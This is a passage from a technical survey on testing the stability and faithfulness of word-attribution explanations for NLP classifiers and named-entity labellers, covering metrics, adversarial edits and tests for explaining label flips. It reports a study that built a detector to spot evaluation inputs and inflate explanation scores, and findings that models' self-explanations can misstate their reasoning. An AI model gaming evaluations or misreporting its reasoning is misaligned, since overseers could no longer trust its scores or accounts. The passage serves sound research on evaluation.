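Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* how much measures of similarity between explanations can disagree. They changed two words in a patient's description of heartburn and compared the LIME explanations from before and after the edit. The similarity was 0.75 by rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top-ranked words, 0.50 by a Spearman measure and 0.10 by what they call Kendall's tau. They also searched for edits that would push the similarity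 below 50%. They succeeded on every text in both datasets with Kendall's tau, but on only 7% of texts in one dataset and 8% in the other with a version of rank-biased overlap that gives more weight to lower-ranked words.

Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall's tau mostly reflects LIME's own sampling noise. Their formula probably contributes to this. Standard Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs of words swap order, but theirs counts the positions at which the two lists contain different words. If the last of six words moves to the top and the rest keep their order, the standard measure is 0.33, while theirs is 0.

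*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) also favours rank-biased overlap, since people mostly look at the top few words. But when diagnosing a flip, a measure that focuses on the top words can miss a lower-ranked word such as "games", which matters because it switched between supporting and opposing the label. One should choose the measure before looking at the flip, and use the same one for the harmless edits.

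### How far maps move in text classifiers

The best-known evidence of instability comes from *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Their program replaces important words with near-synonyms of the same part of speech, discards any edit that changes the predicted label, and keeps the remaining edit that changes the map most. They report that the rank correlation falls by over 20% when fewer than 10% of the words change. The next table shows their results for integrated gradients on film reviews (SST-2) and news (AG News). The "random" columns use an edit drawn at random from the candidates.

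| Rank correlation, under 10% of words changed | SST-2, worst edit | SST-2, random | AG News, worst edit | AG News, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| BERT trained to resist attacks | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The random columns are the better guide to the noise level, because the edits that cause a flip are usually not chosen to damage the map. Their values are still well below 1, so a correlation of 0.8 between the maps before and after a flip would be unremarkable for these models. Sinha and colleagues also set negative correlations to zero before averaging, which makes the maps look somewhat more stable than they are.

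A model's output can change even when its label doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick", and the model's confidence that the review is negative falls from 98% to 57%. The margin drops from about 3.9 to 0.3, so the label nearly flipped. Such drops can't account for all the change in the explanations, because RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 98% even with four words changed.

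Yin and colleagues limited the change in score and still found large differences between explanation methods. These are their rank correlations for BERT after the most damaging edit their search found:

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (unsigned) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
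| LIME | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Random scores | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.39 |

Random scores would normally average zero. They are negative here because the search selects the worst case, so the other rows also understate stability under ordinary edits. Part of the unsigned gradient's lead may come from its missing sign, since a word's score can't switch from supporting a label to opposing it. That switch is often what one wants to see when a prediction flips between location and organisation.

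The kind of edit also matters. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) added seven kinds of noise to the inputs of five language models trained to classify sentiment or hate speech. They correlated the maps from before and after changing 5% of the words. Synonyms changed the maps relatively little, while replacing letters with digits and symbols changed them more. Mask tokens reduced accuracy and the plausibility of the maps the most. Harmless edits should therefore use real words.

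Marjanović and colleagues also checked whether the model's uncertainty could be used to identify poor explanations. On SST-2, greater uncertainty went with slightly less plausible maps, with rank correlations from −0.07 to −0.38 across models and methods. On the hate speech data, it went with more plausible ones (0.10 to 0.45). These figures are for uncertainty about the model's parameters and include the noisy texts. Because the direction of the correlation differed between the datasets, measuring uncertainty can't replace testing the map.

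Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often an edit changed the word that leave-one-out ranked most important, using 64,800 cases from three public datasets (*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*). The top word changed in 47% of cases for the encoders BERT and RoBERTa, but in only 12.5% for four larger language models. The encoders' rate was still about 47% when they counted only cases with an unchanged label. It depended strongly on the type of edit, at about 3% for synonyms and back-translation, 69% for shuffled words and 83% for deleted words.

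Three details weaken the comparison between model types:

- The published formula compares the position of the top word, not the word itself. Deleting "It" from "It was the second costly blunder" moves "blunder" from sixth to fifth place, which counts as a change.
- When several words tie, the leftmost wins. If a large model's probability stays at 1.000 whichever word is missing, all words tie at zero and the first word is "top" both times.
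- RoBERTa kept its label in 100% of cases on all three datasets, even though some edits removed a fifth of the words. A classifier that gave nearly every text the same label would behave like this, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report neither the models' accuracy nor how they trained the encoders for these tasks.

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the cosine similarity of SHAP maps between different texts with the same label, not between a text and its own paraphrase. For BERT on SST-2, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms lowered the average similarity from 0.110 to 0.095 (p = 0.021). Two positive reviews may have no words in common, so their maps can differ completely even if the explanation method is perfectly stable.

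### What changes for token labels

All these results concern labels for whole texts. Yin and colleagues also explained the decisions of a parser, which analyses sentence structure, but did not test whether those explanations were stable. The same procedure can be used for sequence labellers with a few changes.

Each label's map needs its own noise level, because the map for "Indianapolis" may be stable in a sentence where the map for "Cincinnati" is not. An edit counts as harmless only if every word in the name keeps its label, and with a CRF it is safer to require that the neighbouring words keep theirs too. Otherwise the comparison group may include edits that changed a label.

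The labelled word usually has by far the highest score in its own map, as "Paris" did earlier. The comparison should exclude it, because it would stay the top word after almost any edit and keep the top-word flip rate close to zero even if the context scores changed a lot.

Words far from the name may have attributions near zero, so their order is mostly random. Spearman's correlation gives their ranks as much weight as the ranks of the important words. In a long sentence, the correlation can therefore be low because of rank changes that are irrelevant to the label, so it is better to compare only words whose attributions clearly differ from zero in at least one of the maps.

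Replacing a word with a synonym can also change the number of subwords, so every attribution map must combine a word's subword scores in the same way. Sinha and colleagues use the most extreme subword score, but summing the scores is better with integrated gradients.

### Whether an explanation should be stable

One view is that an unstable explanation is defective. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) and *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) both rely on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe: if a model gives the same output for similar inputs, faithful explanations of those outputs should be similar too. The second paper gives the example of a clinician who would neither understand nor trust a model after seeing very different explanations for two health records that look the same and have the same prediction.

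Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, reply that the model may have reached the same label in a different way. If so, a faithful explanation has to change, and the test wrongly penalises it for changing. They add that the same label is weak evidence of the same reasoning, since a model guessing at random between two labels would give the same one half the time.

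To show that this happens, they built a classifier that reveals which words it uses. One part selects about 20% of the words in a film review, and another part predicts the sentiment from those words alone. They then searched for synonym edits that kept the label but changed the selection. Changing 10% of the words could make the model use an entirely different set of words for 31.8% of the reviews, and changing 20% raised this to 50.5%. They counted synonyms as the same word, so the swaps themselves don't explain the result.

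The experiment shows that a model's reasoning can change while its label stays the same, but not that this explains the findings of Sinha and colleagues. A model that must pick a few words may change which words it relies on more easily than an ordinary classifier, which can use all of them a little. The experiment also used worst-case edits. Yin and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their own results, where a low stability score may be due to the model or to the explanation method.

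Ju and colleagues are right that stability alone proves nothing. A method that gave every word the same score would be perfectly stable but useless. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also warn that a stable explanation can be misleading. In tests by Yin and colleagues, LIME was among the least stable methods for BERT, yet removing the words it ranked as important changed the prediction more than with any other method. When an edit flips a prediction, the maps for the two sentences have to differ to explain the change, so perfect stability would be a failure.

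Ju and colleagues suggest testing stability only on confident predictions, where the reasoning is less likely to be random. That makes sense for comparing explanation methods but not for diagnosing flips, because many flips start from a margin close to zero. The noise level should be estimated from harmless edits to the same sentence rather than from an average over easier sentences.

### Separating the method from the model

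Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tested whether the model or the explanation method causes "explanation discrepancy", their term for cases where an edit shifts the model's probabilities and its explanation but not the label. Either could be the cause, because an edit to the input passes through both. They therefore compared noise added to the word embeddings with noise added only to the output probabilities, which bypasses the model. Across three classifiers, four datasets, LIME and two estimates of Shapley values, the explanations' word rankings changed more as the noise in the embeddings grew, but did not change at all with noise in the probabilities. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is the more likely source.

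The second result may follow from the algebra alone. They add noise $\varepsilon_k$ to the probability of each label *k* and rescale, so that for an altered copy *z* of the text

$$\tilde P_y(z) = \frac{P_y(z) + \varepsilon_y}{1 + \sum_k \varepsilon_k}$$

The noise has an index for the label but none for the copy. If it is the same for all copies of a text, it shifts every probability by the same amount and divides them all by the same number. LIME's constant term absorbs the shift, and Shapley values cancel it by subtracting one output from another. The division scales all attributions by the same factor, so their order can't change as long as the denominator is positive. The experiment would then rule out very little about the explanation methods, and it would not rule out the sampling noise that Burger and colleagues describe.

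Tang and colleagues also examined LIME's regression directly. The regression's condition number measures how strongly it can amplify small errors. In simulations with sentences of 20 to 40 words, this number was mostly below 13, and they cite 30 as the limit for a stable system. This is better evidence that LIME does not greatly magnify small changes in the model's output, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on which copies LIME draws.

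Another approach is to compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour does. They illustrate this with a small network that gives nearby points the same label, although its internal vectors for some of them resemble those of the other class. One of their measures divides the relative change in the explanation *e* by the change in the raw output scores *h*:

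$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \right\rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert,\ \varepsilon_{\min}\bigr)}$$

Here *x′* ranges over slightly altered inputs with the same predicted label, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A related measure uses the change in the internal vectors instead. Agarwal and colleagues tested these measures on tables of credit, bail and income data, not on text. Dividing by $e_x$ would also cause trouble in a sentence, because a word with an attribution near zero can dominate the result.

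A simpler ratio for labellers is 1 − ρ divided by the change in the margin. Suppose two harmless edits both give a correlation ρ of 0.77. If the margin moved by 0.05, the ratio is 4.6, and the explanation method may be unstable. If it moved by 1.2, the ratio is 0.19, and the model's behaviour evidently changed too. However, the model may have changed internally even when the margin barely moves, because two large effects inside it can cancel out.

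Three checks together usually separate the two cases:

| Check | Suggests the method is unstable | Suggests the model's reasoning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the identical sentence again | The map moves about as much as after the edit | The map stays the same |
| Compare the margin and the labelled word's internal vectors | Both hardly change | At least one changes clearly |
| Hide the word in question in both sentences | The effect on the margin is the same in both | The effect differs, as the maps indicate |

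The last check uses leave-one-out to measure the interaction between the edit and the word. It is the most direct of the three because leave-one-out has no sampling noise. Edits that don't change the label can have such interactions too. If "ends" and "finishes" also reverse the effect of "games", the model's use of "games" depends on the exact verb, and the label stays the same in those sentences only because the other words keep the margin above zero.

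## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

A stable attribution map can still be wrong about the labeller. Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by working out how the model should respond to altered inputs if the explanation is right, then running the model to check. The most common tests remove words from the input.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two scores start from a rationale *R*, here the set of words with the highest attributions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted label's probability when the program removes the rationale. Sufficiency is the drop when it keeps only the rationale. Both come from the 2020 benchmark ERASER, and Attanasio and colleagues built them into the ferret library. For label *j* at token *i*, they are

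$$\mathrm{comp} = p(y_i = j \mid X) - p(y_i = j \mid X_{\setminus R})$$

$$\mathrm{suff} = p(y_i = j \mid X) - p(y_i = j \mid X_{R})$$

where $X_{\setminus R}$ is the sentence without the rationale and $X_R$ is the rationale alone. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. In a labeller, the labelled word has to stay in both altered sentences, because otherwise the scores mostly measure what happens when the name is missing.

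Suppose a labeller assigns a probability of 0.62 to "Hyderabad" being an organisation in the "minutes" sentence. The table compares two rationales using invented numbers.

| Rationale | P(organisation) without it | P(organisation) with only it and the name | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "costly", "blunder" | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| "second", "minutes" | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.22 | −0.02 |

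"Costly" and "blunder" are the better explanation by comprehensiveness, but "second" and "minutes" are better by sufficiency. The negative value means the model is slightly more confident without the rest of the sentence.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible for any two of three common scores: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity compares the output changes predicted from the explanation with the actual changes. They argue that the scores test different claims. An explanation that lists words can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. If either "costly" or "blunder" is enough to indicate a team, an explanation listing only "blunder" has good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, and both results are correct.

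The scores also depend on how long the rationale is. ferret therefore discards words with negative attributions, tests the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the rest, and averages the results. Attanasio and colleagues compare six explanations of why a model calls "Great movie for a great nap!" positive. In one of them, a version of integrated gradients, all the attributions are negative, so the filter leaves no words to test. It still gets a comprehensiveness of 0.00 and a sufficiency of 1.00, which would normally indicate total failure. The sufficiency can't be a real measurement, because the model's probability for "positive" is 0.92 and can't drop by more than that. The same explanation is the best of the six by ferret's third measure, the rank correlation with leave-one-out scores.

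Another variant counts how often the label changes instead of measuring the drop in probability. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) use it on text-pair classifiers in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, with randomly chosen words as a comparison. That comparison is essential for flips because removing almost any word can change the label when the margin is close to zero, so even a poor explanation would seem comprehensive.

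### Sentences unlike the training data

The main objection to both scores is that the probability may fall because the altered sentence is strange rather than because evidence is missing. Many attribution methods face the same objection, and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) calls it the main drawback of common faithfulness tests.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) put the objection differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the words is certainly what lowered the probability. The problem is that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then tests an explanation by replacing the word with a mask. The model's output for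 a lone mask depends on its random starting weights and training settings, because the training data included no such example.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this weakness in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a complete text, a rationale alone or a text without its rationale. Complete texts went to the ordinary classifier, so their predictions and explanations stayed the same. For the other inputs, the program output whatever probabilities would improve the scores. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Randomly chosen words reached 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME, the best method on the ordinary classifier. An ordinary labeller has no such detector, but the experiment shows that a model's explanation scores can change greatly while its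 behaviour on real sentences stays the same.

One reply is to remove words in a less disruptive way. Hase and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when they removed random words from the input of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers in five different ways. The two least damaging methods were replacing the words with masks and blocking attention to them. On film reviews, replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than masks did. Filling the gaps with a language model's suggestions and averaging the predictions was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because the filled-in text should look the most natural. However, a new word can change the correct answer, for example if "dull" replaces "great", and accuracy alone can't separate that effect from the effect of strange input.

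Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, suggest removing only part of each word. Their "soft" comprehensiveness sets each number in a word's vector to zero with a probability equal to the word's attribution. Soft sufficiency keeps each number with that probability. To compare the soft scores with the usual ones, they measured how often each score rated a real attribution map above a random one:

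| | Usual version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.46 |

The soft versions do better, but tossing a coin would give 0.50 if there were no ties. Either the scores are weak or some attribution methods were little better than random. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that soft scores can be unfair to some methods. If one method's attributions average 0.8 and another's average 0.2, soft comprehensiveness erases four times as much of the text for the first method. The paper proposes correcting for this expected loss of information.

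The most thorough remedy is to train the model on incomplete text. For each training example, Hase and colleagues added a copy that kept only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points. On one question-answering dataset, the best comprehensiveness score that a random search could find fell from 56 to 32 points. Hase and colleagues take such differences as evidence that unfamiliar input can strongly affect the scores.

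Anyone training a new labeller can do the same, but this doesn't help with a published model that already flips, because a retrained copy may flip on other sentences. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The attribution must predict the effects of interventions within a chosen tolerance, and the interventions must be valid, which for masking means that the model saw masked text in training. Replacing "minutes" with "hours" needs no such training, since both sentences are ordinary English. Tests of a flip should therefore use real words wherever possible.

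### Disagreement between attribution methods

Comparing several methods and trusting what they agree on may be a poor substitute for a reliable score. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured how often methods agree in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on five datasets of film reviews and sentence pairs, and explained 500 predictions from each. The table shows Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

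| Methods compared | Lowest of the five datasets | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP | 0.39 | 0.55 |

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.2 means two methods put 60% of word pairs in the same order and 40% in opposite orders. Agreement was considerably higher on a recurrent network, so it also depends on the model.

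These figures don't show which method is wrong, and all the methods may be wrong. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), integrated gradients and Shapley values gave different results although each was computed correctly according to its definition. Two methods may also use different baselines, or identify the same important words but rank the unimportant ones differently.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful. For example, Gradient SHAP builds on integrated gradients, so the two can share errors. Neely and colleagues argue that no method has been shown to be a suitable standard for judging the others. They recommend having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task, but this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

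### Why a flip needs a different test

Suppose the maps for the "minutes" and "hours" sentences both give the most weight to "Hyderabad" and "blunder", and both score very well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both words are in both sentences, so the maps don't explain why the label changed. Another map might identify the word whose contribution changed, but score poorly because that contribution is small in each sentence.

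Shanklin and colleagues treat a faithfulness test as a set of comparisons, a rule for assessing each one and a way to combine the results. All eight scores they analyse compare altered inputs with one original input. An explanation of a flip concerns the difference $F(x^{(1)}) - F(x^{(0)})$, so its test must use both sentences of the pair, or new pairs like it.

Even for single predictions, most published tests concern whole texts. Zhao and Aletras leave sequence labelling to future work. One exception is FRIC, a framework by Tuan-Nguyen and colleagues. According to *Explanation-Guided Medical Named Entity Recognition with Stability and Boundary Awareness*, it evaluates explanations for biomedical NER on four dimensions, including faithfulness.

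Three tests are better suited to explanations of changed predictions: restoring the old label, predicting new label changes and planting a known cause. These tests are proposals rather than established benchmarks for sequence labellers, although each resembles published work on other models.

### Restoring the old label

If an explanation correctly identifies what caused a flip, undoing that factor in the edited sentence should restore the old label. After a one-word edit, undoing the edit always restores the label, so the test has to change something else that the explanation identifies. In the Indianapolis case, one would replace "games", the word the explanation identifies, with a neutral word in the "begins" sentence and see whether the label returns to location. If the explanation identifies an internal state, activation patching can undo the change.

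The control changes a randomly chosen word, or a random state of the same size, in the same sentence. Without it, a high success rate is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, because a label with a margin near zero may change back after any disturbance. Blicharz and Grunwald used this kind of control.

Suppose a developer runs the test on 100 flips, with these invented results:

| | Random change restores the label | Random change does not |
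|---|---|---|
| Changing the identified word restores the label | 22 | 40 |
| Changing the identified word does not | 9 | 29 |

Changing the identified words restored 62 labels, and changing random words restored 31. The two changes had the same result in 51 flips, so those flips don't show which is better. In 40 of the other 49, only changing the identified words restored the label, which would be very unlikely if they were no better than random ones.

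The alteration must differ from the one that produced the explanation. Leave-one-out identified "games" by masking it, which in the earlier "begins" sentence raised the margin from −1.0 to +0.5 and restored the label. Masking it again would only repeat that result. Replacing "games" with "meetings" and then with "concerts" is a fairer test, because the explanation wasn't based on those results. A person should also check that the correct label stays the same, since a city that hosts concerts is more clearly a location than one that appears in a list of fixtures.

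A success shows that the flip depended on the identified word in that sentence. It doesn't show that the word was the only cause, or that it matters in other sentences. A failure doesn't prove the explanation wrong, because "games" and "Cincinnati" may each be enough to indicate sport. If the explanation names both, the test should change them together and compare the effect with that of changing random pairs of words.

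### Forecasting new flips

An explanation that describes the model should also help predict how it will respond to new edits. The developer writes down what the explanation implies, for example that replacing "closes" with a verb for starting flips the labels of city names only in sentences about sport. Someone who has not seen the model's predictions then writes new edited pairs, some that should flip and some that should not. The forecasts have to be final before anyone runs the labeller on these pairs.

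Accuracy is a poor measure here because most edits don't cause flips. If 30 of 200 new edits do, a forecast of "no flip" every time is 85% accurate. It is better to give each forecasting rule the same number of guesses and compare how many flips each one catches. Suppose the developer can mark 40 edits as likely flips. Choosing the sentences with the smallest margins might catch 15 of the 30 flips, and combining the margin with the explanation might catch 24. The explanation would then add information beyond the margin. If both caught 15, the explanation wouldn't improve the forecast.

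Infidelity is a close relative of this test. It draws random changes *I* to the input and compares the change in output that the attributions φ predict with the actual change:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [F(x) - F(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Lower values are better, but an explanation can predict the size of a change well and still fail to predict that the label flips. Suppose the margin is +0.3 and a new edit changes it by −0.5, which flips the label.

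| Explanation | Predicted change | Squared error | Predicted new margin | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | 0.09 | +0.1 | no flip |
| B | −1.5 | 1.00 | −1.2 | flip |

Explanation A has the lower infidelity, but only explanation B predicts the flip. Both measures are useful over many edits. A developer needs the flip predictions to find dangerous edits and the size of the change to understand how the margin works.

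In another related test, Sun and colleagues trained a second model to reproduce a classifier's predictions, with and without explanations of those predictions as extra input, and measured how much the explanations helped. On text-pair tasks, explanations that showed interactions between phrases helped more than scores for single words. However, the second model also received an explanation for each new text. A forecast of flips should use only explanations of old pairs, because explaining the new pair requires running the labeller on it.

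Successful forecasts don't prove that the stated cause is the real one. A rule about sports reports could work because sports reports contain many lists of cities, and the labeller might respond only to the lists. Separating the two explanations requires new pairs that contain a list of cities but no sport, or sport but no list. Conversely, a correct explanation of one flip may forecast almost nothing else if that flip depends on a rare combination of words.

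### Planting a known cause

The tests so far do not compare the explanation with a known correct answer. To make this comparison possible, researchers can train a labeller on data with a deliberate shortcut and check whether the explanation method finds the shortcut. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 protocol by Bastings and colleagues that uses shortcuts to test attribution methods on text classifiers.

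For flips, the shortcut should involve two words, so that the method has something to find besides the edited word. A suitable rule for labelling city names in the training data is this:

| | "blunder" in the sentence | No "blunder" |
|---|---|---|
| "minutes" | organisation | location |
| "hours" | location | location |

To test an explanation method, a developer can train a labeller on sentences where replacing "minutes" with "hours" changes the label only if the sentence contains "blunder". The developer first checks on new sentences that the labeller has learned this rule, then uses the explanation method to identify which unedited word made the edit matter. If there are ten unedited words, a random guess would pick "blunder" 10% of the time. The developer also runs the method on a second labeller, trained on the same sentences without the rule, to check whether the method reports "blunder"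 even when there is no rule to find.

Integrated gradients computed from one sentence to the other assign zero to every unedited word, so they can't identify "blunder". Measuring the interaction by hiding a word should identify it, unless the sentence contains another word that the labeller treats the same way.

Failing this test is strong evidence against a method, because the right answer is known. Passing it is weaker evidence that the method works on real cases, because a planted rule is probably simpler and stronger than whatever makes a real labeller change its label for "Indianapolis", where many words may each contribute a little. The test also evaluates the method as a whole, so it can't show whether the method's explanation of a particular flip in Flair's public model is true.

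TextFocus creates an answer key without retraining. Mariotti and colleagues join two or four texts into a "mosaic", half of them from a target class such as positive reviews and half from other classes. Evidence for the target class should then lie in the target texts, and evidence against it in the others. The score is the share of all attribution that falls on the correct side:

$$\mathrm{TextFocus} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN}$$

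*TP* and *FN* are the amounts of positive and negative attribution in the target texts, and *FP* and *TN* are the corresponding amounts in the other texts. The program divides each text's amounts by its length. The published definitions leave *TN* and *FN* negative, but the score makes sense only if their minus signs are ignored. If the target text has 0.30 positive and 0.05 negative attribution per token and the other text has 0.10 and 0.15, TextFocus is (0.30 + 0.15)/0.60, or 0.75.

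The researchers tested six methods on three DistilBERT classifiers:

| Mean TextFocus | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Integrated gradients scored 0.51 on a model with random weights, so the high scores depend on what the classifier has learned. Gradient SHAP agreed most closely with integrated gradients in Neely and colleagues' table but did no better than chance here, so agreement with a good method is evidently not enough to show that a method is faithful. Zhao and Aletras's experiment used DeepLIFT and gradient times input, and the chance-level results for both methods may also help to explain why the scores in that experiment so often failed to rate real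 maps above random ones.

The answer key is coarse because it accepts any word in the right text, even "the". It is also only approximately correct, because a positive review can contain criticism. Mariotti and colleagues reduce this problem by using only texts that the classifier labels correctly. A mosaic of four reviews is an unusual input for a classifier trained on single reviews, although changing the order of the texts made little difference.

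TextFocus still tests explanations of one prediction, and its texts have one label each. For a labeller, one could place an unrelated sentence next to the Indianapolis sentence and check that the attribution for the city's label stays within the Indianapolis sentence. That would detect gross errors, but it wouldn't show whether a method can find "games" within that sentence.

### Explanations that a model writes itself

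A prompted language model can label "Hyderabad" an organisation and add a sentence explaining why. Such self-explanations are easy to read, but the model generates them as text, and they may not describe how it chose the label.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test that comes close to the problem of explaining flips. The test inserts words that change a model's prediction and checks whether its new explanation mentions them. In one example, the model reads that a man wears a black suit and judges the statement "A tall person in a suit" to be neither implied nor contradicted. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changes the prediction to "contradiction", but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention "blue".

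The test used versions of T5, a small language model by current standards, trained to produce both labels and explanations. A second model suggested some of the insertions, and the rest were random adjectives and adverbs. The ranges cover four ways of training the models.

| Task | An insertion changed the prediction | Inserted word missing from the explanation, among those cases | Both, among all test cases |
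|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (e-SNLI) | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Which sentence defies common sense? (ComVE) | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

Atanasova and colleagues warn that these percentages cover only cases where the search found a suitable word, so they are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. A better search would find more such cases. An inserted word can also make the model rely on another part of the text, in which case an explanation that leaves out the insertion could be right. The researchers expect this to be rare but did not test it.

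In the "blue" example, the suit is black, so the edit changes the correct answer and the example isn't a flip in the sense used here. The same procedure still works for a prompted labeller. After changing "minutes" to "hours", one can check whether the explanation of the new label mentions the time. An explanation that gives a completely different reason is suspect. One that mentions the time has passed only a weak test, since it must also say why the time matters. If the model's output is randomly sampled, each version also needs several runs.

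In a second test, which resembles a sufficiency test, Atanasova and colleagues turned the reasons in an explanation into a new input and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. On e-SNLI, they could construct such an input for only 39% to 45% of cases, and the prediction changed in about a fifth of those. On ComVE, they could construct one for every case, and the prediction changed in 23% to 40%.

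Later work tests larger models in other ways, but not on NER labels. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* computes one attribution map for a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and another for its written explanation, then correlates the two. Across two Llama models and four datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with a form of integrated gradients. Training the models to write more consistent explanations raised the correlation for the attribution method used in training, but not for the other method. The result therefore depends on attribution methods whose own faithfulness is in doubt. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the answer and the explanation draw on the same words, and the explanation could still misdescribe how those words affected the answer.

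*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) measures the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the evidence that a model cites. It points out that when a model explains in English its answer about a text in another language, it can cite evidence that is enough to support the answer even though the answer doesn't depend on it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports a 2024 finding by Fayyaz and colleagues that attribution methods gave more faithful explanations than prompting did.

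That ranking may depend on the faithfulness test. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, scored self-explanations with two recent faithfulness measures and used the highest-scoring ones as examples in prompts. The two measures could differ substantially on which explanations were faithful. Choosing examples by faithfulness improved the models' answers slightly on average, but sometimes made them worse, depending on the measure, the task and the model.

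A written explanation of a flip is most useful as a hypothesis. If a model writes that Hyderabad is an organisation because the sentence describes a match, one can test that claim with the same restoration and forecasting tests used for an attribution map. One would change the words that suggest a match, leave the time word alone, and check whether the label returns to location more often than after random changes.

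## From single cases to a general cause and a repair

In *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues describe a model that labels "Ronaldo" as a person in "Ronaldo will play nine matches against Manchester United", but as an organisation when "games" replaces "matches". They conclude that the model relies too much on the word "matches". One changed label can't support this general claim, because the model may instead mishandle "games".

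To find a general cause, one can explain a batch of flips, look for a recurring factor, and use it to predict what happens in sentences outside the batch. Suppose words about sport, such as "games" and "blunder", appear in the explanations of 12 out of 30 flips between location and organisation. The labeller might be using signs of sport to tell clubs from places. If so, harmless edits should flip the labels of place names more often in sports reports than in other news, and less often once neutral words replace the sports words. One can check both predictions on a whole corpus.

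A factor can also recur just because it is common. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* reports that 32% of the organisations in the CoNLL-2003 test set occur in sports scores. If flips affected all organisations equally, about a third would involve sport, so 12 out of 30 is weak evidence that sport causes them. The same count is also needed for edited pairs that did not flip.

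### Memorised names

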